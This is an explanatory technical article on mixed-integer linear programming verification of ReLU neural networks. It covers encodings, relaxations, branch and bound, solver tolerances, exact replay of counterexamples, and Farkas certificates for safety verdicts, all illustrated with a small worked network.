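# Checkable counterexamples and unchecked safety verdicts in mixed-integer verification of neural networks

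## What does a MILP verifier answer, and what does each answer claim?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to settle whether a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set. The set might be all images that differ only slightly from one photograph, and the property might be that the network gives them all the same label. Testing cannot settle this because there are too many inputs to try. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10^236 possible images.

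One family of verifiers rewrites the question as a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problem, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver, often a commercial product such as Gurobi or IBM's CPLEX, then does the search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that that year's winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks, alongside its main method, which uses graphics processors to compute bounds.

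### Properties and counterexamples

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A negative result becomes 0 and a positive one stays unchanged. The output layer usually has no ReLU. The network's function is piecewise linear, meaning that it is linear on every region of inputs where no neuron's value before the ReLU changes sign.

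A verification problem combines a network f with an input set C and a property P. The statement to prove is that if x lies in C, then the output f(x) satisfies P (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*). A common case is local robustness, which takes an input with a known correct label and requires the network to assign that label to every input within a distance ε of it (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023, *When to Trust AI*).

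The negation of the property is that some x in C, called a counterexample, has an output for which P fails. Verifiers work on this negation, and the competition's input files express it as a list of conditions that a counterexample would meet. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) therefore means that the property is violated, and "unsat" means that it is proven.

"Violated" means that at least one bad input exists in C, and a single example is enough to establish it. "Safe" means that no input in C is bad. Bunel and colleagues stress that the verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one. Attack programs, which search for misclassified inputs by following the network's gradients, can therefore establish only "violated". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared such an attack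 with their MILP verifier on a classifier of handwritten digits. At the largest perturbation they allowed, the attack succeeded on 39.22% of the test images, while the verifier found bad inputs for 48.98%.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how all this works. Let the input x lie in [-1, 1], and let

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x - 1/2)
- y = h1 - h2

where y is the output. The property is "y is at most t", for some number t. When x is negative, both neurons give 0 and so does the output. Between 0 and 1/2 only the first neuron is on, and y equals x. Above 1/2 the second neuron cancels any further growth, so y stays at 1/2. The true maximum is therefore 1/2. For t = 0.4 the property fails, and x = 1/2 shows it. For t = 0.6 the property holds, but there is no x that one could point to in support. What supports it is the argument over the three pieces of the input range, and in a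 network with n neurons the number of on/off patterns to consider can reach 2^n.

### The encoding

Everything in the network is linear except the ReLUs, so these are what the encoding has to deal with. Write z for the sum that enters a neuron and h for the value that leaves it, and suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero. Tjeng and colleagues introduce one binary variable a per neuron, 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and impose

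- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z - l·(1 - a)

With a = 0 the third constraint pushes h down to 0, and the second then requires z to be no greater than 0. The fourth reads h ≤ z - l and has no effect, because z is never below l. With a = 1 the second and fourth constraints together give h = z, the first requires z to be at least 0, and the third is idle. The whole-number solutions are exactly the input-output pairs of a ReLU. (At z = 0 either value of a will do.)

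The constants l and u have to come from somewhere. The cheapest source is interval arithmetic, which pushes the range of the inputs through the network one layer at a time. In the example the first neuron receives a sum between -1 and 1, and the second a sum between -3/2 and 1/2. The full encoding is then:

| Part of the network | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Input | -1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| First neuron | h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ a1, h1 ≤ x + (1 - a1) |
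| Second neuron | h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x - 1/2, h2 ≤ (1/2)·a2, h2 ≤ x - 1/2 + (3/2)·(1 - a2) |
| Output | y = h1 - h2 |
| Whole numbers | a1 and a2 are 0 or 1 |

To search for a counterexample, one adds the constraint y ≥ t. The negation of "y is at most t" is y > t, but linear programs have no strict inequalities. The substitution is cautious because the property must hold if y ≥ t has no solution, but it can produce a false counterexample. When t = 1/2, for example, the solver can return x = 1/2, where y = t, although the property is true. One can also maximise y without the added constraint and compare the result with t. Bunel and colleagues bring every property into this second form by appending layers that compute a single number, which is positive if the property holds for the input and negative if it fails.

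The encoding is correct only if its bounds are valid. Suppose a programming error set u to 0.3 instead of 1 for the first neuron. The constraint h1 ≤ 0.3·a1 would then rule out every x above 0.3, the largest remaining y would be 0.3, and the property with t = 0.4 would appear to hold. The solver's output would not show that those inputs had been excluded.

When the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, it needs no binary variable, which makes verifying real networks tractable. Tjeng and colleagues report a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where on average only about 121 could switch within the allowed perturbations, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. A second network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 such neurons and took 136 seconds per image.

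### The relaxation and its gap

Solvers can quickly handle linear programs without whole-number variables, so they begin by letting a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This new problem is called the LP relaxation. It keeps every solution of the original problem and adds new ones, so its maximum value of y is never below the true maximum.

For a single neuron, one upper limit on h, u·a, grows with a, while the other, z - l·(1 - a), shrinks. They meet at a = (z - l)/(u - l), so h ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l). Plotted against z, the permitted values of h now fill a triangle whose two lower sides are the true ReLU.

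For the first neuron of the example, this gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. The output y subtracts h2, so maximizing y makes h2 as small as the relaxation allows, which is max(0, x - 1/2). Hence y is at most (x + 1)/2 - max(0, x - 1/2). This bound rises until x = 1/2 and then falls, so its maximum is 3/4, reached at x = 1/2, a1 = 3/4, h1 = 3/4 and h2 = 0. But the network's actual output at x = 1/2 is 1/2, so no input produces the state that the relaxed solution describes.

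So the relaxation proves y ≤ 3/4 and no tighter bound, which would be enough for t = 0.8 but leaves t = 0.6 undecided.

Loose constants widen the gap. If l = -10 and u = 10 replaced the first neuron's true range, the encoding would still be correct, but the relaxation would only prove y ≤ 5.25. Tjeng and colleagues tested a milder version by replacing each pair of bounds with one symmetric constant, and the average number of cases the solver explored per image rose from about 2 to about 1,279.

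The relaxation is looser when a neuron has several inputs, even if the bounds are tight. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) describe a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.5) for inputs between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0 it outputs 0, but the relaxation permits 0.25, and they prove that the excess can be arbitrarily large in other cases. Solvers tighten the relaxation with cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. When Anderson and colleagues switched off the cutting planes, all 100 of their instances on a small digit classifier reached the 30-minute limit.

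### Branch and bound

Where the relaxation is too weak, the solver splits the problem into cases. For t = 0.6 it is enough to split on the first neuron:

| Case | What it implies | Largest y in the relaxation | Settles t = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | nothing new | 3/4 | no |
| a1 = 0 | h1 = 0 and x ≤ 0 | 0 | yes |
| a1 = 1 | h1 = x and x ≥ 0 | 1/2 | yes |

In the first new case, y equals -h2, which is never positive. In the other, y equals x - h2, which is at most 1/2 because h2 is at least x - 1/2. The second neuron stays relaxed in both cases. Every x belongs to one of the two cases, so y is at most 1/2 everywhere and the property holds.

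This procedure is called branch and bound. In general, the solver keeps a list of open cases, picks one, splits it and computes a bound for each part. It discards a part if the relaxation has no solution or the bound already suffices. Otherwise, it puts the part back on the list. A case that the solver closes without further splitting is a leaf of the resulting tree. If y ≥ 0.6 is among the constraints, the linear programs at both leaves in the example are infeasible, and each has a set of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, that combines the constraints into a contradiction.

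The solver maintains two numbers as it runs, which the manual entry on Gurobi's *ObjBound* describes. When it maximises, one is the value of the best solution found so far. The other is the dual bound, which no solution can exceed if the solver has computed it correctly. In the example, the dual bound is 3/4 before the split and 1/2 after it, the larger of the two leaf values. Anderson and colleagues find MILP attractive for verification because a valid dual bound on the right side of the threshold guarantees robustness, which a search for good solutions alone cannot do.

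The two numbers take very different amounts of work to justify. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats a single solution on the wrong side of the threshold as a counterexample that ends the run, but counts the property as verified only once every part of the split domain has a sufficient bound. If the solver wrongly closes one leaf out of a million, that leaf may have contained a counterexample.

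### What the solver returns

A verifier built on a solver must derive its verdict from the solver's result. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists 17 possible outcomes, but for a verdict they reduce to a solution, a statement of infeasibility, a bound, or a failure to finish.

A solution is a list of values for all the variables. For t = 0.4 the solver might return x = 0.5, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and y = 0.5, with a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. The verifier takes x from this list and reports "violated".

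If the solver concludes that the model is infeasible, it returns the status code INFEASIBLE, which the manual explains as "Model was proven to be infeasible". The verifier then reports "safe". For t = 0.6, that single code takes the place of the whole case analysis in the table above.

If the verifier instead maximises y, it compares the dual bound with t. Any bound of 0.6 or less implies the property, so the verifier need not wait for the exact optimum. A related status code, CUTOFF, means that the optimum is worse than a user-specified value, and no solution information is available. A run that stops at its time limit may still have a usable dual bound. If it does not, the verdict should be "unknown".

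### Tolerances

Solvers compute in double-precision floating-point arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits and rounds nearly every result. An exact constraint check would reject many correct solutions because of rounding alone, so solvers use a feasibility tolerance, the amount by which a solution may violate a constraint and still count as satisfying it. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default of 10^-6 for ordinary constraints and 10^-5 for the distance of an integer variable from a whole number. The corresponding constraint setting in CPLEX, described in IBM's *feasibility tolerance*, also defaults to 10^-6.

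A solver should accept any solution that is feasible in exact arithmetic and reject any that violates a constraint by more than the tolerance. Between those limits is a grey zone where it may do either and both answers count as correct, so the tolerance is not equivalent to adding 10^-6 to every right-hand side. Tobias Achterberg of Gurobi explained this in *Hidden feasibilityTol during solve, more strict than default?* (ChristianW, 2018), replying to a user whose models were infeasible in one version of Gurobi but solvable in an older one that a colleague used. The constraints in those models contradicted each other only in the seventh or eighth decimal place.

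The running example has such a zone just above t = 1/2. At t = 0.5000005, the property holds because y never exceeds 0.5. But x = 1/2 violates the constraint y ≥ t by only 5·10^-7, so the solver may return it as a solution or report the problem as infeasible, depending on its version, settings or random seed.

The tolerance on whole numbers allows larger errors when the constants in the encoding are larger. The solver accepts a1 = 0.99999 as 1, and the constraint h1 ≤ x + (1 - a1) then lets h1 exceed x by 0.00001. If the constant were a million instead of 1, h1 could exceed x by about 10. This is another reason to use tight neuron bounds, and Gurobi's manual warns of the same effect in general.

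Under Achterberg's rules, tolerances can produce spurious counterexamples, because they let in points that are not quite solutions, but they should never cause a solver to lose a genuine counterexample. His first rule, however, describes what a solver ought to do, and rounding can make it fail to do so. The manual demonstrates this with a linear program of 975 constraints, whose optimal value is about -4,497. Multiplying its variables by constants gives a mathematically equivalent problem, yet after a random rescaling by factors of up to 10^8, Gurobi stopped almost at once and wrongly reported the model as "infeasible or unbounded". The rescaling was deliberately extreme, with coefficients from about 10^-13 to 10^15, and the manual attributes the result to fixed tolerances and distorted geometry, not to a bug. A stricter tolerance is not a safe remedy either. IBM warns that if users set it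 too low, CPLEX "may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible".

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it returns "safe" only when the property holds. It is complete, in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition, if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier that solves only the LP relaxation is sound but incomplete. It can prove the example safe for t = 0.8 but has to return "unknown" at t = 0.6. Usage varies somewhat. Bunel and colleagues apply "unsound" to methods that can only find violations, such as the attack programs above, although these never return "safe" and so meet the definition of soundness given here.

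MILP verifiers count as complete because a network has finitely many neurons, and so finitely many ways to set them all on or off. Once branch and bound has split on every neuron, nothing is left to relax, and each remaining case is an ordinary linear program that describes the network exactly on its region of inputs. Solving those programs must settle the question. Completeness doesn't guarantee that this happens quickly, and Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some queries open.

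It also assumes that the solver solves each linear program exactly, without rounding or tolerance. Completeness and the usual proofs of soundness are therefore claims about the algorithm in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues observe that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic, which no computer running the network or the solver performs. For the example at t = 0.5000005, the algorithm's only correct answer is "safe", but a floating-point solver that works as documented may return "safe" or "unsafe".

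## How is a claimed counterexample re-checked, and how exact is the check?

A solver's wrong "unsafe" answer is easy to catch because it comes with an input that anyone can replay, which means running the network on that input to see whether it violates the property. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) therefore consider numerical errors in a verifier less of a worry for counterexamples than for safety verdicts.

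### The procedure

Replay uses only the network, the property and the proposed input, so a mistake in the solver, the MILP encoding or the neuron bounds cannot carry over into the check.

The re-check starts by keeping only the input from the solver's solution. The solver's values for the neurons and binary variables satisfy the constraints only up to a tolerance, and the resulting error in the output can be larger than the feasibility tolerance. In the running example with t = 0.500005, suppose the solver returns x = 0.5 with a1 = 0.99999, which lets h1 exceed x by 0.00001. With h2 = 0, the solver's output value is y = 0.50001, which is above t. The network's actual output at x = 0.5 is 0.5, which is below t, so relying on the solver's y would lead to a false report of a violation.

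*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with the outputs listed in counterexample files. Each file was supposed to contain both the input and the network's output, but some outputs were missing, and others differed from what ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers used to execute the networks, computed from the same input. The organisers discarded all the listed outputs and recomputed them.

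The next step is to test whether the input lies in the allowed set, this time with no tolerance. Solvers apply their tolerance to the bounds on variables too, as FICO's *FEASTOL* documents for the Xpress solver, where the default is 10^-6. A solver that has to keep x between -1 and 1 may therefore return x = 1.0000005. The property "h1 is at most 1.0000002" would hold, since h1 never exceeds 1 on the allowed range, but at x = 1.0000005, h1 is also 1.0000005. A forward pass alone would confirm this false counterexample, and only the test of the input rejects it. A returned solution can also exceed the tolerance. A Gurobi support article explains the warning that the solver prints when this happens, and the sample message shows a violation of about 6.1·10^-6 against the default of 10^-6.

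Ladner and colleagues explain that the check should not allow a tolerance, because loosening the constraints changes the verification problem. An "unsat" instance may become "sat", and two verifiers with opposite answers could then both be right. In the 2026 competition, the organisers tested inputs against the original specification exactly. If a verifier's input falls just outside the allowed set, the verifier can move each coordinate to the nearest allowed value and replay the new point. A point that passes the check is accepted regardless of how it was found.

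For robustness around an image, the test subtracts the two images pixel by pixel and takes the largest difference. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that this test has a precise meaning on any hardware that follows IEEE-754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, because no error accumulates. They still required their images to pass it in both single and double precision, since Gurobi works in double precision internally. Many networks take single-precision inputs, with about seven significant digits, and rounding the solver's x to that format can push it out of the set, so the conversion has to come before the test.

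The last step is to run the network on the claimed counterexample and check the output against the property itself rather than the solver's constraint y ≥ t, because that constraint also admits outputs equal to t.

### Why the arithmetic can be exact

Every finite floating-point number is an integer multiplied by a power of two, where the exponent may be negative. For example, single precision stores 0.1 as 13,421,773 divided by 2^27. The weights of a trained network are therefore rational numbers, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) defines them that way.

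A ReLU network multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with 0. Each of these operations turns fractions into fractions, so a program that stores whole numbers of any length can compute the output as an exact fraction and compare it with the threshold. One such computation shows whether the input is a counterexample for the real-valued network. The same holds for other piecewise linear operations, such as taking a maximum. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid generally produce irrational values, so a program can only compute an interval that is certain to contain the output. This still shows whether the input is a counterexample unless the threshold lies inside the interval.

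Evaluating the network in exact fractions takes little computation. In a fully connected network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The ACAS Xu networks, a long-standing benchmark, issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, according to a table by Kaulen and colleagues. A single-precision weight has 24 significant binary digits, so each layer lengthens the fractions by a few dozen digits, and the outputs end up with a few hundred. An ordinary computer should finish the calculation in well under a second.

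The largest network in the same table has 138 million parameters, and its convolutional layers apply each weight at many positions in the image. An exact pass through this network would take far longer, but the number of operations is still fixed in advance. Replaying a single input determines which neurons are on, so there is no need to search the up to 2^n on/off patterns of n neurons that make the original problem hard.

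### A false alarm in the running example

Let t = 1/2 + 10^-9, which lies in the grey zone just above 1/2. The property holds, but at x = 1/2 the output is below t by a thousandth of the default tolerance. The solver may therefore accept the point, and a verifier that relied on the solver's result would report "violated".

Exact replay goes as follows:

1. x = 1/2 lies between -1 and 1, so the input is allowed.
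2. h1 = ReLU(1/2) = 1/2.
3. h2 = ReLU(1/2 - 1/2) = 0.
4. y = 1/2 - 0 = 1/2.
5. 1/2 is less than 1/2 + 10^-9, so the property holds at this input.

The claimed counterexample is a false alarm, but a replay in single precision could have missed this. Neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 1/2 are about 6·10^-8 apart, so t would be rounded to 1/2. A test for y ≥ t would then compare 1/2 with 1/2 and wrongly confirm the violation. Double precision separates the two numbers here, but it would fail in the same way if the gap were small enough.

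A stricter tolerance would not reliably prevent such alarms. Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* gives 10^-9 as the lowest value a user can set, which is exactly the gap in the example, so the point would still be on the edge of the grey zone. A very strict setting also brings the worse risk of a false "infeasible". AIMMS's *Feasibility*, a manual page from a modelling-software company, warns Gurobi users of this risk, as IBM warns CPLEX users. Replay would have caught the false alarm, but it cannot catch a false "infeasible" because that verdict comes with no input to run.

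### After a rejected counterexample

If replay rejects the input, a "violated" verdict has no support. The verifier can report "unknown" or continue the search, but it cannot report "safe", because replay has ruled out only one input as a counterexample and the solver may have stopped searching when it found that input.

In the example, "safe" would happen to be true. It would be false if the network had a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x - 0.99), and the output were y = h1 - h2 + h3, because at x = 1 the output is 0.51 and the property fails. The new neuron is off at x = 1/2, so the solver can still return the same point as before, and replay rejects it with the same calculation. A verifier that reported "safe" because of that rejection would miss the counterexample at x = 1.

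If the search continues, the verifier can split the current case on a neuron that is still relaxed, or try small changes to the input in the hope of finding a real violation nearby. It can instead maximise y. For the original two-neuron network, a dual bound of 1/2 would be a legitimate basis for a "safe" verdict, but the verdict would then depend on the solver's floating-point calculation of that bound, with no support from replay.

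Splitting ends once every neuron is fixed as on or off. If the solver and the replay still disagree in such a case, the cause is the solver's arithmetic and tolerances, and the case is undecided. A verifier that closes the case because the candidate failed replay is unsound.

### Replay on the deployed network

Exact replay shows whether the input is a counterexample for the real-valued network. A user may care more about whether the network gives a bad output on this input when deployed on a particular machine with particular software. The only way to find out is to run it on that machine with that software, and the result can differ from the exact one.

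Jia and Rinard point out that the network's output, unlike the input test, has no precise definition until someone specifies the computation down to the bit. They used five implementations of convolution that come with PyTorch and treated each as a separate candidate definition of the network. ONNX, the file format used by the competition, does not settle the definition. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), it does not necessarily prescribe the order of the arithmetic operations, and the competing verifiers are supposed to reason about the real-valued network anyway. That study translated the networks into C code to have a fixed reference and replayed counterexamples on the code.

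In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could produce different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware. An input could violate the property on the machine that ran the verifier but satisfy it in the organisers' evaluation environment. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, and they published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance on the violation and one without.

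Rounding makes a floating-point total depend on the order in which the computer adds. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Exact arithmetic on the same three stored numbers gives a total between these two, very slightly above 0.6. So if the property is "the sum is at most 0.6", only the first order gives a violation, which exact replay confirms. A neuron may add hundreds of terms, and its rounding error carries into later layers.

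The order varies because fast processors add several numbers at once and then combine the partial sums, and they differ in how many they take at a time. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) attributes the order jointly to the hardware and the routine that the software selects while running, not to any decision by the model's author. It also cites the documentation of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, which states that no routine guarantees bit-for-bit identical results across architectures.

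Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how common such differences are. They ran fixed image classifiers on fixed inputs on 75 hardware configurations and got up to 26 different output vectors for the same model and input. On ordinary processors, each configuration always reproduced its own result. On graphics processors, 39 of 99 outputs changed between runs on the same platform. Graphics processor software picks a convolution algorithm for each layer by timing the candidates just before the first run, so other activity on the machine can change the choice. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 runs with the same model and data produced four different outputs.

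These deviations rarely change a label. In slides for the same work, Schlögl and colleagues show an image that two Intel processors labeled "Shirt" with confidence 0.98742348 and an AMD processor labeled "Shirt" with confidence 0.98742346. For a second image, the Intel processors gave "Shirt" at 0.50000011, while the AMD processor gave "Coat" at 0.49999996. The differences are tiny in both cases, but the second image lies almost exactly on the boundary between the two labels.

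Counterexamples from a MILP solver are more vulnerable to rounding error than ordinary images. The solver only requires y to reach t, and solutions of linear programs tend to lie on their constraints, so the input it returns may have almost no margin. Near the boundary, a tiny change to the input can change the result through rounding alone. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by at most 10^-6, the outputs fluctuated irregularly, although no neuron switched on or off and the real-valued network was therefore linear over that range.

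A larger margin protects against this. By a standard bound from numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order, where u is about 6·10^-8 in single precision. For a neuron with 784 inputs, n·u is about 5·10^-5. If the exact margin exceeds the error that can build up over all layers, every order of summation leads to the same verdict. Some fast convolution algorithms do more than reorder the sum and need a separate bound. A verifier can look for inputs with a large margin by maximising the violation instead of stopping at the first point that reaches the threshold. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware. Networks that run in integer arithmetic avoid the problem, because integer addition without overflow gives the same total in any order.

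For inputs without such a margin, fixing one reference machine and software version makes the outcome reproducible but, as Ladner and colleagues concede, still dependent on the implementation. Exact arithmetic removes that dependence, but only for the real-valued network. An input that passes exact replay refutes a "safe" verdict about the real-valued network, even if the deployed network handles it correctly. If only the deployed network misbehaves, the verdict about the real-valued network stands. The fault is still real for anyone who relies on the machine running it, and a proof about the real-valued network would not have ruled it out.

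## Why does a safety verdict come with nothing to check?

A safety verdict doesn't include an input that can be run through the network, so checking it requires some other kind of evidence. For a single linear program, such evidence exists and is short. A MILP verdict, however, depends on many linear programs and on the steps that connect them, and solvers normally don't output a record of either.

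### Evidence for one linear program

The constraints of a linear program can be written as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of variables and each row is one inequality, with an equation counting as two. If we multiply rows by non-negative numbers and add them, the resulting inequality holds for every solution. So if the variables cancel and leave a false statement, such as 0 ≤ -1, the program has no solution.

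Farkas's lemma adds that this method never fails. Whenever a linear program has no solution, some combination of its rows gives a contradiction. Formally, exactly one of these two statements is true:

- some v satisfies Av ≤ b
- some list of multipliers λ satisfies λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

The list λ is the Farkas vector. Both statements cannot be true together, because then 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0.

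In the running example with t = 3/5, branch and bound closed the property with two leaves, a1 = 0 and a1 = 1. In each of them it is enough to add four constraints, all with multiplier 1:

| Leaf | Constraints | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| a1 = 0 | h1 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ h2, y = h1 - h2, 3/5 ≤ y | 3/5 ≤ 0 |
| a1 = 1 | h1 ≤ x, x - 1/2 ≤ h2, y = h1 - h2, 3/5 ≤ y | 3/5 ≤ 1/2 |

Neither leaf can contain a counterexample, because one in the first leaf would require 0 ≥ 3/5 and one in the second would require 1/2 ≥ 3/5.

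The same arithmetic can prove a bound. Suppose the solver maximises cᵀv under the constraints Av ≤ b. Any λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = cᵀ gives cᵀv = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb for every feasible v. This is weak duality, and the bound is valid for every such λ, even if it is loose. For example, adding half of h1 ≤ a1 to half of h1 ≤ x + (1 - a1) gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. Adding half of h2 ≥ 0 to half of h2 ≥ x - 1/2 gives h2 ≥ x/2 - 1/4. Subtracting the second result from the first gives y ≤ 3/4, the same bound that the relaxation gave before the split.

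Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, checks a Farkas vector with three tests in exact arithmetic: no multiplier is negative, every variable cancels when the multiplied constraints are added, and the number left over is negative. This takes roughly one multiplication per non-zero coefficient, and a linear program with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The checker uses only the multipliers and the constraints, so its result does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers, even if the solver made rounding errors. The solver company MOSEK argues in a note that users should expect such a certificate whenever a linear program is infeasible.

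### From one leaf to the whole verdict

No Farkas vector refutes the running example as a whole. Before the split, the relaxation at t = 3/5 has a solution with y = 3/4, so by Farkas's lemma no combination of the constraints gives a contradiction. The contradictions appear only after the split, so the evidence has to include the whole tree.

Real trees are much larger than this one. Isac and colleagues added proof production to the Marabou verifier and recorded more than 1.46 million leaves for 113 safety verdicts on the ACAS Xu networks. That is an average of about 13,000 leaves per verdict, and each leaf needs its own vector.

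The leaves must also cover every case. When t = 2/5, the property is false, but in the leaf a1 = 0 the same addition as before gives 2/5 ≤ 0, which is a valid refutation of that leaf. If a proof file contained only this leaf, and the checker tested only the vectors in the file, the checker would accept a false verdict. The checker in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) therefore confirms at every split that the two branches are the on and off cases of one ReLU in the problem.

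**Neuron bounds.** A Farkas vector refutes the constraints in the file, whether or not they describe the network. The programming error discussed earlier set the first neuron's upper bound to 0.3 instead of 1. With t = 2/5, the leaf a1 = 1 then contains h1 ≤ 3/10, and adding constraints gives the contradiction 2/5 ≤ 3/10. The refutation is correct for the constraints in the file, but those constraints don't describe the actual network. Gokavarapu's proof that the encoding is exact therefore assumes valid bounds for every neuron.

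Each bound therefore needs its own justification. If a bound follows from linear constraints, multipliers for those constraints are enough to prove it, by weak duality. Other bounds depend on the shape of the ReLU. For example, if the sum entering a neuron is at most 1, its output is at most 1, but the relaxed constraints may be too loose to prove this, however they are combined. Desmartin and colleagues give their checker a fixed list of such rules. A solver may tighten bounds many thousands of times in a run, and Isac and colleagues considered it impractical to store a proof for each tightening. They instead keep one vector for each current bound and update it, so that it can always be used to derive the bound directly from the original limits and the splits.

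**Cutting planes.** Because a cutting plane excludes some relaxed solutions, no combination of the constraints can produce it. Its justification must use the fact that some variables are whole numbers. In the running example, the second neuron can be on only if the first is on, so a1 ≥ a2 is a valid cut. One can derive it as follows:

1. From x ≤ h1 and h1 ≤ a1, it follows that x ≤ a1.
2. From 0 ≤ h2 and h2 ≤ x - 1/2 + (3/2)·(1 - a2), it follows that x ≥ (3/2)·a2 - 1.
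3. Together these give a1 ≥ (3/2)·a2 - 1.
4. Multiplying by 2/3 and adding a third of a1 ≥ 0 gives a1 - a2 ≥ -2/3.
5. Since a1 - a2 is a whole number, it must be at least 0.

Steps 1 to 4 are ordinary addition, and a Farkas-style checker could confirm them. Step 5 is a rounding rule. The cut does not follow without it, because the point x = h1 = h2 = 0 with a1 = 0 and a2 = 2/3 satisfies the relaxation but violates the cut.

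Rounding up can also go wrong in floating-point arithmetic. A right-hand side of 0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3 is exactly 0 and should stay 0, but double precision evaluates it to about 5.6·10^-17, which rounds up to 1. A solver that used this 1 would add a cut that removes feasible solutions. Solvers normally leave a margin before they round, but their output does not show whether the margin was large enough in a particular run. They also use many kinds of cut. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* lists separate settings for Gomory, implied-bound and lift-and-project cuts, among others, and by default the solver sets automatically how many of each to add.

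Before the search starts, solvers presolve the model, simplifying it by fixing variables, removing constraints and tightening coefficients. *Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes primal reductions, which keep every feasible solution, from dual reductions, which may remove feasible solutions as long as at least one optimal solution remains.

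Suppose one pixel of an image has weight 0 in every neuron of the first layer. Presolve may then fix the pixel at any allowed value, such as 0. This removes every counterexample in which the pixel has another value, but the verdict stays correct because changing the pixel to 0 in a removed counterexample gives one that remains. Summing constraints cannot prove that the pixel is 0, because that is not true of every solution. Hoen and colleagues instead have the solver record the replacement, here "set the pixel to 0", and prove that it keeps all constraints satisfied and does not worsen the objective.

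Proofs often leave out preprocessing. According to Hoen and colleagues, exact MILP solvers as of 2024 could certify their main search, but only on the assumption that presolve was correct. Likewise, in the experiments of Isac and colleagues, Marabou finished preprocessing before it started producing a proof.

### What a user can export from a solver

While running, a MILP solver holds the data behind a "safe" verdict in memory, but the documented interfaces expose very little of it.

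Gurobi does provide a certificate when a single linear program is infeasible. Gurobi's *Linear Constraint Attributes* describes its two parts. FarkasDual is the vector λ, and FarkasProof is the amount by which the combined inequality fails when every variable takes the value within its bounds that comes closest to satisfying it. With the multipliers in the table above, this amount is 3/5 for the leaf a1 = 0 and 1/10 for a1 = 1. If the variables have finite bounds, small rounding errors in λ need not invalidate the proof, because anyone can recompute the amount exactly and check whether it is still positive.

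Gurobi's infeasibility certificate is off by default, and the setting that turns it on, InfUnbdInfo, affects only linear programs. The certificate also requires a basis from the simplex method, so a run that detects infeasibility with the interior-point method alone produces no certificate. *Farkas Infeasibility Proof*, in the manual for the modelling software AIMMS, likewise limits the option to linear programs and MILPs with the whole-number requirement dropped. Dual values, which would justify a bound by weak duality, are available only for convex models with continuous variables.

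Other solvers provide similar information. The CPLEX routine documented in IBM's *CPXXdualfarkas and CPXdualfarkas* returns a Farkas vector after the dual simplex method finds a linear program infeasible. Calandrini (2023), in *Farka's lemma*, asked the developers of the open-source solver HiGHS for an equivalent and was told that HiGHS supplies a dual ray, which gives the same information in another form.

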